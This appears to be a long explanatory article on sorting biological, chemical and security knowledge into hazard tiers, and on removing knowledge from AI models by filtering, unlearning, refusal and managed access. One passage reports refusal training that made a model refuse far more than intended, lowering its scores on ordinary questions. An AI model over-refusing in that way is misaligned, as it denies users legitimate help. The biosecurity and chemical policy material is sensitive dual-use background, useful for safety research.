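# Hazard tiers of technical knowledge, and which tier to remove from AI models

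## What the three hazard tiers mean and what can be done with them

Hazard tiers sort technical knowledge by how much it would help someone build a weapon or carry out an attack. Scientists and security officials have argued for decades about where to draw such lines. The argument now extends to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because they learn expert biology, chemistry and computer security from very large collections of text. A developer who wants to keep a model from helping with a weapon has to decide which knowledge to act on.

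One influential answer comes from a figure in *The WMDP Benchmark*, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024). WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and computer security. The figure has three coloured levels, with these examples:

| Tier | Colour | Biology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Green | General biology, such as the fact that mitochondria power the cell | General computer security, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware |
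| Intermediate | Yellow | Expert-level virology | Precursors to vulnerability research, the search for exploitable flaws in software |
| Most dangerous | Red | Bioweapons | Attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids |

Chemistry has no column in the figure, although 412 of the benchmark's questions are about it.

Li and colleagues want to reduce the hazards of the most dangerous tier by measuring and removing knowledge from the intermediate tier, while keeping as much of the general tier as possible. They take this indirect route because a dataset of the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that helped build the benchmark, adds in *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* that someone could leak or steal such a dataset. The removal method therefore targets whole topics.

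The intermediate tier thus serves as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. The benchmark's questions relate to that knowledge in one of three ways. Some cover a precursor, which is research that leads towards the dangerous work. Others cover a neighbour, which belongs to the same topic but leaves out the sensitive part. The rest cover a component, which is one of several parts an attack needs. For these, the question writers chose parts with mainly offensive uses.

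The plan assumes that the tiers are related closely enough that a model which loses the intermediate one also loses much of the most dangerous one. It also assumes that people can manage without the intermediate tier. The WMDP experiments gave some support to the first assumption and some reason to doubt the second, since the models also lost introductory virology and computer security. A model with a low test score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary steps.

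### Dual-use knowledge and information hazards

Much of the intermediate tier is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a computer security benchmark of 430 tasks built on existing software flaws, starts from the observation that the same help with diagnosing a vulnerability is useful to a maintainer who wants to fix it and to an attacker who wants to exploit it.

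The tiers draw on the broader idea of an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several types. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as a weapon blueprint. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility, even one already in the open literature.

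The tiers mostly grade detail, so they fit some of these forms better than others. A blueprint is easy to place in the most dangerous tier, but an idea hazard can fit into one sentence that looks like general knowledge, and an attention hazard may consist entirely of published facts. Bostrom argues that public information can still do further harm, because an adversary has a vast number of possible avenues to search and anyone who singles out the most potent ones shortens the search. Even so, he writes that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. Clumsy attempts at suppression also tend to draw attention to what they are meant to hide.

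*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applied the concept to biology and found no "bright lines" between information that could only do harm and information that anyone can safely share. It described a "fuzzy penumbra" of intermediate hazard, close to what the WMDP figure later coloured yellow. Lewis and colleagues recommended judging information in this penumbra case by case, whereas the WMDP plan removes it by topic.

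In one of their cases, caution made it harder to find out how serious a threat was. In 2013 researchers identified what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They published the finding but withheld the genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to obtain the toxin. This also limited the number of groups that could work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories eventually received the strain, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

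### The questions inside a single label

A label such as "intermediate" combines at least four judgments: how severe the harm could be, how close the item is to a finished weapon, how easily someone could find it elsewhere, and how much defenders, such as vaccine researchers and security engineers, need it.

The answers can differ. Suppose, for example, that the residents of a small town most fear a prankster who rings the church bells all night, and they want to grade three pieces of information.

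| Item | Severity of the prank | Closeness to a finished prank | Difficulty of finding it elsewhere | Defenders' need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair manual for the bell timer | High | Low | Low, since the library has a copy | High, since the repairer uses it every week |
| Note on where the spare tower key hangs | High | High | High | Low |
| Full instructions for ringing one doorbell and running away | Low | High | Low | Low |

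The manual ranks alongside the note about the key on severity, but below even the doorbell instructions on closeness. The library copy and the repairer's weekly use are both reasons to leave it alone. The town could defend putting the manual in any of the three tiers, depending on which column it cares about most.

The columns are harder to fill in for real information. Lewis and colleagues suggest giving an item a high rating only if it adds a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. They also judge closeness by what is still missing. One piece of a puzzle is less hazardous when many others remain unknown, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous. That piece may be tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists seldom describe in their papers.

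Some evidence suggests that experts judge more consistently when they answer such questions separately. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked three doctoral candidates to rate model answers to 173 high-risk science questions. They measured the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.568 when the raters gave a single score for harmfulness. It was higher for executability (how complete and workable an answer is), at 0.811, and for net-new risk (how much the answer adds to what the public can already find), at 0.768. Three raters are few, but the pattern fits the researchers' explanation that people asked for a single score weigh its parts differently.

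Their own harm score puts the parts back together with a formula:

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. E and N are executability and net-new risk, each from 1 to 4. A vague answer to a question of severity 5, with nothing new in it, scores 5 × 1 × (1 + 1) / 8 = 1.25. A complete and novel answer to a question of severity 2 scores 2 × 1 × (4 + 4) / 8 = 2. The answer on the milder topic is more harmful, which a tier based on topic alone would not show. An answer can also score highly when each fact in it is easy to find, because the rating for net-new risk takes into account whether the model has combined scattered public facts into a workable whole.

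The formula does not account for how much defenders need the knowledge. *SciHazard* addresses that need separately, with 600 legitimate questions that reuse alarming vocabulary to check whether models refuse too much. Risk frameworks in biology have a similar gap. In *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger (2024) describe four factors that the US National Academies set out in 2018: how easy the technology is to use, how well it would serve as a weapon, what an actor would need in order to use it, and how far others could limit the harm. None of these factors covers benefits, and DiEuliis and colleagues complain that most discussion has concentrated on risks.

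The factor about actors matters because a hazard depends partly on who holds the information. Lewis and colleagues point out that even with perfect knowledge, only a large, state-like actor could build a nuclear weapon, while a single person could exploit a flaw in banking software. A tier defined with states in mind may therefore be wrong for lone attackers.

Sorting knowledge by specificity also affects how to interpret a model's test scores. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, classifies 138 of its 3,773 chemistry and biology knowledge items as enabling and 304 as hazard-specific. Models scored up to 16.8 percentage points lower on the enabling items than on the full set. A good general science score can therefore overstate a model's knowledge of the material that matters for weapons.

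### What the tiers do not grade

The same fields have several other systems of levels, and a high level in one need not mean a high level in another. Laboratory biosafety levels, for example, grade containment. *Safety risks and ethical governance of biomedical applications of synthetic biology* quotes the World Health Organization's definition of biosafety, which is about preventing unintentional exposure and accidental release. A pathogen may need a very secure laboratory even though most textbook facts about it belong in the general tier.

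Control lists grade materials, such as particular pathogens, toxins and chemicals. A government can lock up or count a material, but knowledge spreads by copying. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* notes that this spread can change the threat without any material changing hands. Lists also don't cover work on anything that hasn't yet been added to them. The National Academies advised the US government to look for strategies that manage emerging risks better than lists of agents do.

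Data tiers grade datasets, including raw measurements that no person could read as instructions. The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, for example, sort biological datasets into five tiers by how much they could increase dangerous capabilities in AI models. Capability tiers grade what a model can do, which depends on its reasoning and tools as well as the facts it has stored. Removing knowledge can lower a model's capability, but a developer still has to test whether it did.

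### Four measures a developer can apply

Data filtering comes first, before training begins. Developers find documents that contain the unwanted knowledge and remove them from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, targeted proxy knowledge about biological threats. Filtering also removes whatever else the model could have learned from those documents, since they rarely contain only hazardous facts.

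Unlearning changes a model after training so that it loses chosen knowledge. The WMDP method pushes the model towards a novice's responses on hazardous text while keeping its behaviour steady on ordinary text. The Center for AI Safety's summary of *The WMDP Benchmark* contrasts unlearning with existing safeguards, which teach a model to withhold knowledge it still has. Filtering and unlearning are both forms of capability removal, and both risk collateral loss, which is the loss of harmless or useful knowledge along with the target.

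Refusal with monitoring leaves the knowledge in the model. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests, use filters to check its inputs and outputs, and monitor for misuse. Deciding how much to refuse is difficult. *BioTIER* (2026) contrasts developers who refuse broad categories of biology with others who permit more and may let through information that is highly relevant to misuse. Models trained to refuse can also refuse far more than intended. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) applied a simple form of refusal training to a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the model's average score on biology, virology and non-science questions fell from 79.7 to 47.9 per cent. Results varied widely between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

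Managed access gives fuller capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes risk levels for the tools, criteria for deciding which users are legitimate, and ways to verify them. The checks give an overseer some view of how people use a tool, which removal alone does not.

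Developers can combine removal with managed access. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to ordinary users and the original to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. A newer technique, described in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), would produce both versions from one training run. Developers confine the dual-use knowledge to a small subset of the parameters during training, and can then delete that subset before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) demonstrated the technique by removing Spanish and Wikipedia's biology from small models, so it remains a proof of concept for weapons knowledge. Determined people can sometimes undo safeguards, which is one reason to use several together.

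There are three main positions on which tier developers should remove. The first is that they should remove the intermediate tier, because the most dangerous knowledge depends on it and nobody can safely assemble a full collection of the most dangerous material. The second is that they should remove only the most dangerous tier, because researchers and defenders need too much of the knowledge just below it. The third is that they should keep every tier in the model and control who can use the knowledge, because it serves both legitimate and harmful ends.

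## How biological knowledge and data are sorted by hazard

Governments and researchers sort biology by hazard in four main ways: by organism, by type of experiment, by topic, and by what an AI model would learn from a dataset. Officials developed the rules on organisms and experiments for laboratories, while sorting by topic and by data comes from work on AI. The same virus can get different hazard ratings under different approaches, because one is based on the physical virus and another on data about it.

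### By organism

The simplest approach is to list dangerous agents by name. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program lists several dozen viruses, bacteria, toxins and other agents that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. Laboratories must register before they possess, use or transfer anything on the list, and anyone who handles the agents must pass a security check.

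Tier 1 contains the listed agents that officials consider to pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse causing mass casualties or devastating economic effects. It includes the Ebola and smallpox viruses, the bacterium that causes anthrax, and the foot-and-mouth disease virus, which threatens livestock. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents have extra duties, such as regularly checking that their staff remain reliable.

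A list of organisms is easy to apply to a laboratory, which either holds a listed organism or doesn't. It is much less helpful for sorting knowledge, since anyone may read or write about anthrax without registering, and a farmer's guide to anthrax in cattle names the same Tier 1 agent as a document about anthrax weapons. A developer who removed every text that mentions a listed organism would therefore remove material from all three hazard tiers, including the general one.

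In January 2020, the select agent list also had no entry for the virus that causes COVID-19, because scientists had only just found it. Partly for this reason, some US rules are moving away from lists of named agents. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reports that from 13 October 2026 companies that sell made-to-order DNA must look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. By 2 October, the government had not issued the guidance meant to explain how to do this.

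### By type of experiment

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed looking at what an experiment would achieve. The Fink report named seven "experiments of concern": those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to treatment, increase its virulence (how severely it harms its host), help it spread, change the range of species it infects, help it evade detection, or enable its use as a weapon.

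US policy at first combined this idea with a list. From 2012, the government's rules on "dual-use research of concern" applied only to projects that involved one of 15 named agents or toxins and could have one of seven worrying effects. A 2024 policy widened the rules and split them into two categories. Category 1 covered dual-use research of concern on a longer list of agents. Category 2 covered research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning those that experiments have made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to overcome immunity, to the point where they might threaten the public.

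The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potential "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties.

The replacement came in July 2026, in the form of the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It leaves the select agent rules in force but drops the separate list of agents that the earlier research policies used. Research is now dangerous, and ineligible for federal funding, if it meets three conditions:

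- It involves a biological agent.
- It seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or a changed host range.
- It could have significant negative consequences for society.

Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven outcomes were already in the Fink report. Making a host population more susceptible and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent were added later.

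The first condition excludes very little, since a biological agent can be any microorganism that harms any living thing or damages equipment. Most of the sorting therefore depends on the third condition. The policy defines significant negative consequences as substantial harm to areas such as public health, agriculture, the economy or national security, and an information hazard can count as one.

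A borderline project is "potential" dangerous research if experts would expect it to lead to one of the outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. Such a project may receive funding only after an independent body confirms that it doesn't meet the full definition.

Scientists disagree about whether this is an improvement. Wain-Hobson welcomes the case-by-case review of borderline work because no list can anticipate everything biology will produce. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, worries that the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on information hazards in biotechnology, believes the policy is intended to discourage all research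 into infectious disease.

The projects the government had already paused give some support to these worries. Huxiu reports that there were 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. These projects might fit the wording of one of the seven outcomes, but they are far from being pandemic weapons. The US National Institutes of Health notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the agency has detailed rules, due by mid-November 2026.

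A more basic limitation for AI developers is that the policy mostly exempts research done entirely on a computer, including the design of new biological agents, unless a country or organisation "of concern" is involved. The rules apply once a researcher proposes to make the designed agent in a laboratory. Developers can tell from the seven outcomes which properties of a pathogen worry officials, but not which texts or data would teach a model about those properties.

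### By topic

The WMDP benchmark sorts biology in a way that suits language models, since text comes with topics. Its 1,520 biology questions fall into six categories:

| Category | What it covers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Viral vector research | Viruses that scientists modify to carry genes into cells | 345 |
| Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Published research on making pathogens more transmissible or virulent | 281 |
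| Dual-use virology | Virology with both legitimate and harmful uses | 240 |
| Expanding access | Ways in which more people could obtain pathogens | 152 |
| Bioweapons and bioterrorism | Past programmes and attacks | 502 together with the next row |
| Reverse genetics and easy editing | Rebuilding and altering viruses | See the row above |

Li and colleagues chose these topics by working through the steps an attacker would take. The attacker would plan, design an agent, build it, test it, learn from the results, and release it. For example, the history of bioweapons and research on enhanced pathogens belong to the planning step, while reverse genetics belongs to the building step. They kept questions about release to a minimum because they considered information about releasing pandemic pathogens too sensitive for a public test.

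Most of the questions concern agents that can spread from person to person, which the researchers believe pose most of the new risk. They also included some material on anthrax, which is highly lethal but doesn't spread this way.

Choosing the topics also required judging who needs the knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that viral vectors are important in gene therapy, but they included the topic because they thought wide public access to the information would bring little value and could do harm. More than a fifth of the biology questions depend on that judgment, and a gene therapy researcher might well disagree with it.

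Availability counted for less. According to Li and colleagues, the material for the building step is mostly knowledge that a person with little skill can easily find online. That suits a public benchmark, but a topic can therefore fall in the intermediate tier even when removing it from a model would keep little from someone with a search engine.

Topics are also broad. In their unlearning tests, the researchers used the names of the six categories as keywords for the biology they wanted to remove from the model. A keyword such as "viral vector research" covers a safety review of a gene therapy as well as material an attacker might want.

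### By what the data would teach a model

Many AI models in biology learn from genetic sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements instead of ordinary text. Such data are hard to sort by topic, but a model can still learn from a table of measurements to predict which changes would make a virus more dangerous. Some developers have left viral data out of their models for this reason, but they have had to guess what to leave out. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu says there is no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks.

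Pannu and her co-authors designed the Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) to fill this gap. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, define each of the five levels by what an AI system could be expected to learn from the data:

| Level | What the data could teach an AI system | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything that the higher levels don't cover | The vast majority of biological data |
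| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Viral sequences and protein structures |
| BDL-2 | For virus families that could probably cause pandemics in non-human animals: crossover between species, environmental stability, host range, susceptibility of hosts, and evasion of diagnosis or detection | Sequences with functional annotations; tests of which species or tissues a virus can infect |
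| BDL-3 | For virus families likely to infect humans: transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion, and resistance to medical countermeasures | Sequences with functional annotations; laboratory tests of these properties; results from animal studies |
| BDL-4 | For variants from virus families likely to cause human pandemics: transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion beyond that of known natural forms | Annotated sequences of variants with these enhanced properties |

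Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. Functional data describe what a virus or one of its parts does, for example how tightly a protein binds to a cell. A functional annotation is a label that attaches such information to a sequence.

The names imitate the biosafety levels for laboratories, but the numbers don't correspond.

The properties in the definitions come from the long debate about experiments. Comparing them with the earlier lists shows that the new scheme also ranks them:

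| Property or outcome | Fink report (2004) | US policy (2026) | Data level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater virulence or harm | Yes | Yes | BDL-3 or BDL-4 |
| Greater transmissibility | Yes | Yes | BDL-3 or BDL-4 |
| Overcoming immunity or vaccines | Yes | Yes | BDL-3 or BDL-4 |
| Resistance to treatment | Yes | Yes | BDL-3 |
| Evading detection | Yes | Yes | BDL-2 |
| Changed host range | Yes | Yes | BDL-2 |
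| Greater environmental stability | As part of weaponisation | Yes | BDL-2 |
| More susceptible hosts | No | Yes | BDL-2 |
| Recreating an extinct agent | No | Yes | No level of its own |

The levels are narrower than the other approaches because BDL-1 to BDL-4 mention only viruses. Taken literally, the definitions put all data about the anthrax bacterium in BDL-0, although it is a Tier 1 select agent. This fits the scheme's focus on pandemics. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, Pannu explains that anthrax doesn't spread between people and that reliable antibiotics exist, whereas a new pandemic virus could arrive before any test, treatment or vaccine. A government more worried about a local attack than a pandemic would need a different scale.

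Pannu thought that 99 per cent was "a pretty good guess" for the share of data that would remain open, at BDL-0. She added that nobody has real numbers, because nobody tracks these datasets comprehensively. She expects the strictest controls to affect a few dozen laboratories at most.

### Who could use the data

The proposed controls build up from one level to the next:

| Level | Access control | Security measures |
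|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | None, with optional monitoring | None |
| BDL-1 | Managed access | Records of who used the data and for what stated purpose, limits on bulk downloads, alerts for unusual behaviour, risk scores |
| BDL-2 | Accredited identity | All of the above, plus hardware security keys, hidden marks that help to trace leaks, and alerts shared between institutions |
| BDL-3 | Approval for each use | All of the above, plus a secure research environment, decoy data to expose intruders, and checks on typing and cursor patterns |
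| BDL-4 | Screening in advance | All of the above, plus facial recognition, a record of where data came from, and risk models trained across several institutions |

At BDL-1, a researcher would need little more than an account and a legitimate reason for using the data. At BDL-3 and above, the data would stay inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system to which researchers send their code. The system runs the code and releases only results that have passed a check. OpenSAFELY, a platform in England, already works in this way with health records. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop researchers from taking a trained model out of the system, because the model might carry the dangerous capability with it. (NTI's framework for managed access deals with the related question of who may use finished biological AI tools.)

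These environments would be expensive, and nobody has shown that they can support very large AI training runs. The researchers therefore want the US Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could use. They also propose an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules, which would apply to both private companies and scientists with government grants. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, receive a decision by a guaranteed deadline, and be able to appeal.

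The rules would apply only to new data, so datasets that are already public would stay public. This makes the plan more practical, since nobody can recall a file once people have copied it. It also means the controls would do little at first and matter more as laboratories produced new measurements.

How much they would eventually matter depends on how much of the dangerous data is still to come. Pannu argues that functional data are a useful point of control because they are expensive to produce and require laboratory expertise. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a chapter from a US National Academies report, gives this view some support by noting that well-curated datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures. If so, many of the most informative functional datasets may not exist yet. Viral sequences, however, are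 already widely available.

### Placing three datasets

Three imaginary datasets show how the definitions work.

The first collection contains the genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. It belongs in BDL-0 because the definition of BDL-1 specifies "eukaryote-infecting" viruses, and bacteria are not eukaryotes. A collection of tomato virus genomes would be in BDL-1, since tomatoes are eukaryotes. The scheme would therefore put more restrictions on the tomato virus genomes, even though neither virus type can infect people.

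Another laboratory has collected plain genetic sequences from viruses that infect pigs and ducks. Animals are eukaryotes, so the data are at least BDL-1. They don't reach BDL-2, because the sequences in its examples come "with functional annotations", and these have none. Suppose the laboratory now adds a column recording which species each variant can infect. A model trained on that column would learn about host range, which is one of the properties in BDL-2. If the viruses come from a family that could cause a pandemic in animals, the dataset moves up to BDL-2, even though the sequences haven't changed.

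The last dataset contains measurements of how well human antibodies recognise different versions of a protein from a virus family that infects humans. It belongs in BDL-3 because it provides functional data about "immune evasion" in a family "likely to infect humans". It would move to BDL-4 if the family were likely to cause human pandemics and the data could teach a model how variants evade immunity better than known natural forms do.

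Small changes to this last example make it harder to place. The definition of BDL-4 requires properties enhanced beyond natural forms, but one of the examples under it is functional tests on families with pandemic potential, with no mention of enhancement. Two careful reviewers could therefore put the same measurements in different levels. If the laboratory had measured how long the virus survives outside the body, the data might not fit any level. Environmental stability appears only in BDL-2, which covers families that could cause pandemics in animals, and a family that infects only humans doesn't clearly belong there.

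Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary and expect the board to specify virus families, types of data and quantities. The board would also need to tighten the wording, because the definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to enable an AI system to learn something. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves criticise that phrase as too vague in US research policy, which asks scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" to result from an experiment.

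### Whether functional data matter most

The researchers acknowledge that their ordering of the levels assumes functional data contribute more to dangerous capabilities than sequences do. This is why plain sequences are in BDL-1 and most functional data are in higher levels. They reason that cells and organisms are complex and noisy, so it should be difficult to predict from a genome alone how easily a virus will spread or how ill it will make people.

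Some evidence already suggests that models can learn more from sequences than this implies. Bloomfield and colleagues note that several models predict viral fitness, roughly how well a virus replicates, without additional functional data. They also describe an experiment in which sequences from human-infecting viruses made a model better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Plain sequences, which are BDL-1 data, thus improved prediction of immune evasion, a BDL-3 property.

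If large collections of sequences turn out to be enough to develop a BDL-3 capability, the scheme's strongest controls would be in the wrong place. Someone could develop that capability from data that require only an account. They might not need even that, because the rules would not apply to sequences that are already public. The researchers accept that they would then have to revise the framework.

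Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on virus tasks when their developers left out viral data. These results suggest that a model can't easily make up for missing viral data with other biological data, which is encouraging for data controls in general. But they don't show how much functional data would add to a model that already had the sequences. To find out, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without each type of data and compare what they can do. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for systematic tests of this sort.

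It is also unclear whether bacteriophage data belong at the bottom of the scale. Pannu warns that if it becomes easy for a model to design a bacteriophage, it may also become easy to adapt the approach to viruses that infect people. Evo 2's training data included bacteriophages but not viruses that infect eukaryotes, and Pannu describes its performance on the tasks of concern as effectively random. Bacteriophage data therefore did not give that model a useful ability to work with human viruses, though a more capable model might generalise further.

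### The COVID-19 objection

Data controls could also slow the response to a new disease. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), Turner, an academic at the University of Virginia, asked how the levels would have worked in early 2020. He supports the general idea of the framework but thinks much of the early research on the virus might have been placed in BDL-3 or even BDL-4. This includes studies of how mutations affected the virus's ability to bind to human cells and evade antibodies. Those studies helped scientists understand the threat, but they are also the sort of functional data the scheme is designed to restrict.

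Bloomfield and colleagues had anticipated the problem, and say that policymakers should lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing disease outbreak". A related article by the same group in *Science*, published a month before Turner's question, recommends that governments set up expert panels with the power to make such exceptions.

Turner knew about the exception and objects to its timing. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying the virus's structure and how it entered cells. Vaccine developers had begun to choose candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. In January, a panel would have had to decide whether the outbreak was "significant" before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and the panel might not have met by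 then.

Under the 2026 US policy on experiments, even an expedited review can take up to 30 days. Research is eligible only if it is critical to national security or responds to an officially declared emergency. If a data panel had started work on the day the first genome appeared and taken 30 days, it would have finished on 9 February.

The controls would have affected some of the research more than the rest. The genome was a plain sequence, so it would have been in BDL-1, and researchers could have used it after registering. Pannu also points out that computational design was one of the quickest parts of making the vaccines, while clinical trials, regulation and distribution took much longer. A short delay in access to data might therefore have delayed the vaccines less than one would expect. It would have mattered more for diagnostic tests and early models of the disease's spread, which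 governments needed within weeks.

The exception might also exclude useful research from before the outbreak. Pannu explains that vaccine designers could work so quickly because earlier studies of SARS-CoV-1, the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak, had already shown the importance of the spike protein on its surface. The exception covers data about the pathogen causing the outbreak, which in 2020 was a different virus, so functional data on SARS-CoV-1 might have stayed restricted. Scientists who already had approval could have kept using the data, and everyone could have read the published conclusions, but groups new to coronaviruses would have had to apply during the emergency.

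Turner asks for an exception that works quickly, without bureaucratic deliberation. One option would be to lift the controls automatically whenever a health agency reports an outbreak of an unknown virus, including the controls on data about its close relatives. That would have worked well in January 2020, but it would also release sensitive data during many smaller outbreaks that never become pandemics, and nobody could withdraw the data afterwards.

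## How chemical knowledge is sorted by hazard

The main system for sorting chemical hazards is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans chemical weapons and places the chemicals that most concern governments in three lists, called schedules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty and uses the schedules to decide which chemicals to monitor. But the schedules sort substances, so the WMDP researchers needed a different way to sort the chemical knowledge in AI models.

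### The three schedules

The guidelines in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* cover toxic chemicals and their precursors, which are the ingredients for making them. The two main criteria are how dangerous a chemical is and how much peaceful use it has.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of a toxic chemical | A history as a weapon, or a high risk of becoming one | A significant risk | A history as a weapon, or some other risk |
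| Role of a precursor | Used in the single final stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical | Used in one of the final reactions, or otherwise important | Important in making certain chemicals in Schedules 1 and 2 |
| Peaceful use | Little or none | Not made in large commercial quantities | May be made in large commercial quantities |

Past use as a weapon can count towards placing a chemical in either Schedule 1 or Schedule 3, so the choice often depends on the second test. Sarin and phosgene have both killed people in war. Sarin, a nerve agent, has almost no peaceful use and is in Schedule 1. Phosgene, which damages the lungs, is in Schedule 3 because factories make large amounts of it for products such as plastics.

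The same two tests explain why a precursor can be in a lower schedule than the agent it is used to make. Imagine a nerve agent that takes several steps to make. The first step uses a chemical that printers buy by the tonne for ink, and the last uses a specialised ingredient with no other purpose. The specialised ingredient could join the agent in Schedule 1, because it is only one step away. The ink chemical would more likely be in Schedule 3, because anyone with a barrel of it would still have most of the work to do, and strict controls would mostly burden printers.

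The lower schedules therefore impose lighter duties. In the UK, a site must declare its plans in advance if it expects to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, according to UKNA's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide from the country's national authority for the treaty.

Some entries in the schedules cover a whole family of related chemicals, so nobody can avoid the rules by making a small change to a molecule. The lists also grow. According to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority, governments had declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals by the end of 2023, including 84 that were new to Schedule 1.

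### Why the schedules do not define a weapon

The schedules in the annex identify the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may check. The annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". That definition depends on intent, under a rule called the general purpose criterion.

Under this rule, every toxic chemical and precursor is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a purpose that the treaty allows. Even then, it is exempt only if "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", a condition quoted in NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*. A laboratory that kept far more of a toxic chemical than its experiments needed would have trouble meeting this condition.

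Chlorine shows why the rule is necessary. It isn't on any of the schedules, and towns use it to disinfect their water, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to harm people. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains this in connection with the 2018 attack on Douma in Syria. The rule also covers toxic chemicals that nobody has invented yet, which a list can't do.

Chayes, Meselson and Smith argued in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that the general purpose criterion also applies to riot control agents such as tear gas, because all of them are toxic chemicals under the treaty. Police may use tear gas for law enforcement at home, but an army that uses it as a method of warfare is using a chemical weapon.

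A developer therefore can't assign a chemical to a tier from a list alone. Treating the schedules as hazard tiers would put chlorine with the harmless substances, despite its history. Sorting by intent would create a different problem, because a document has no intent. The same page on chlorine could help an engineer at a waterworks or someone planning an attack, and a developer choosing training data can't know which of them will ask the model about it.

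Intent is easier to judge when a particular person asks for something. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of the organisation's scientific advisers, suggests several possible signs that someone is misusing AI, including unusual patterns of queries on platforms for planning chemical synthesis and work on toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". A company can look for these signs only while people are using its tools, so they help little in deciding what to remove from a model beforehand.

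### From substances to knowledge

Even a perfect list of dangerous substances would not show which knowledge about them is dangerous. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a page for the general public, names sarin and several other nerve agents and describes how they affect the body. Doctors need this information to recognise and treat poisoning. These facts belong in the general tier, even though the substances themselves belong in the highest schedule.

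Conversely, a detailed plan for a chlorine attack could belong in the most dangerous tier without mentioning any scheduled chemical. The OPCW's advisers clearly don't expect the schedules to include every ingredient that matters, because they recommend that the organisation explore AI tools to look for new ways of making known agents, especially from chemicals that no schedule covers.

Removing every document that names a Schedule 1 chemical would therefore take out too much, as would removing every document that names a listed organism. It would also miss hazardous documents that mention only unscheduled ingredients or general laboratory methods.

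### Sorting by stage

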